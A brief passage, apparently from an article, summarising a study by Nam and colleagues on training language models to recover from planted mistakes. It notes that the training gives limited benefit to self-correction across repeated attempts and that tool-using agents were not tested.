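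The training also helped little when the models made several attempts of their own in a row. Nam and colleagues point out that a model that ignores a planted mistake only regains an ability it already had, whereas correcting its own mistake may require solving a problem it couldn't solve the first time. They tested question answering without tools, so it is unknown whether an agent trained this way would repeat fewer tool calls.
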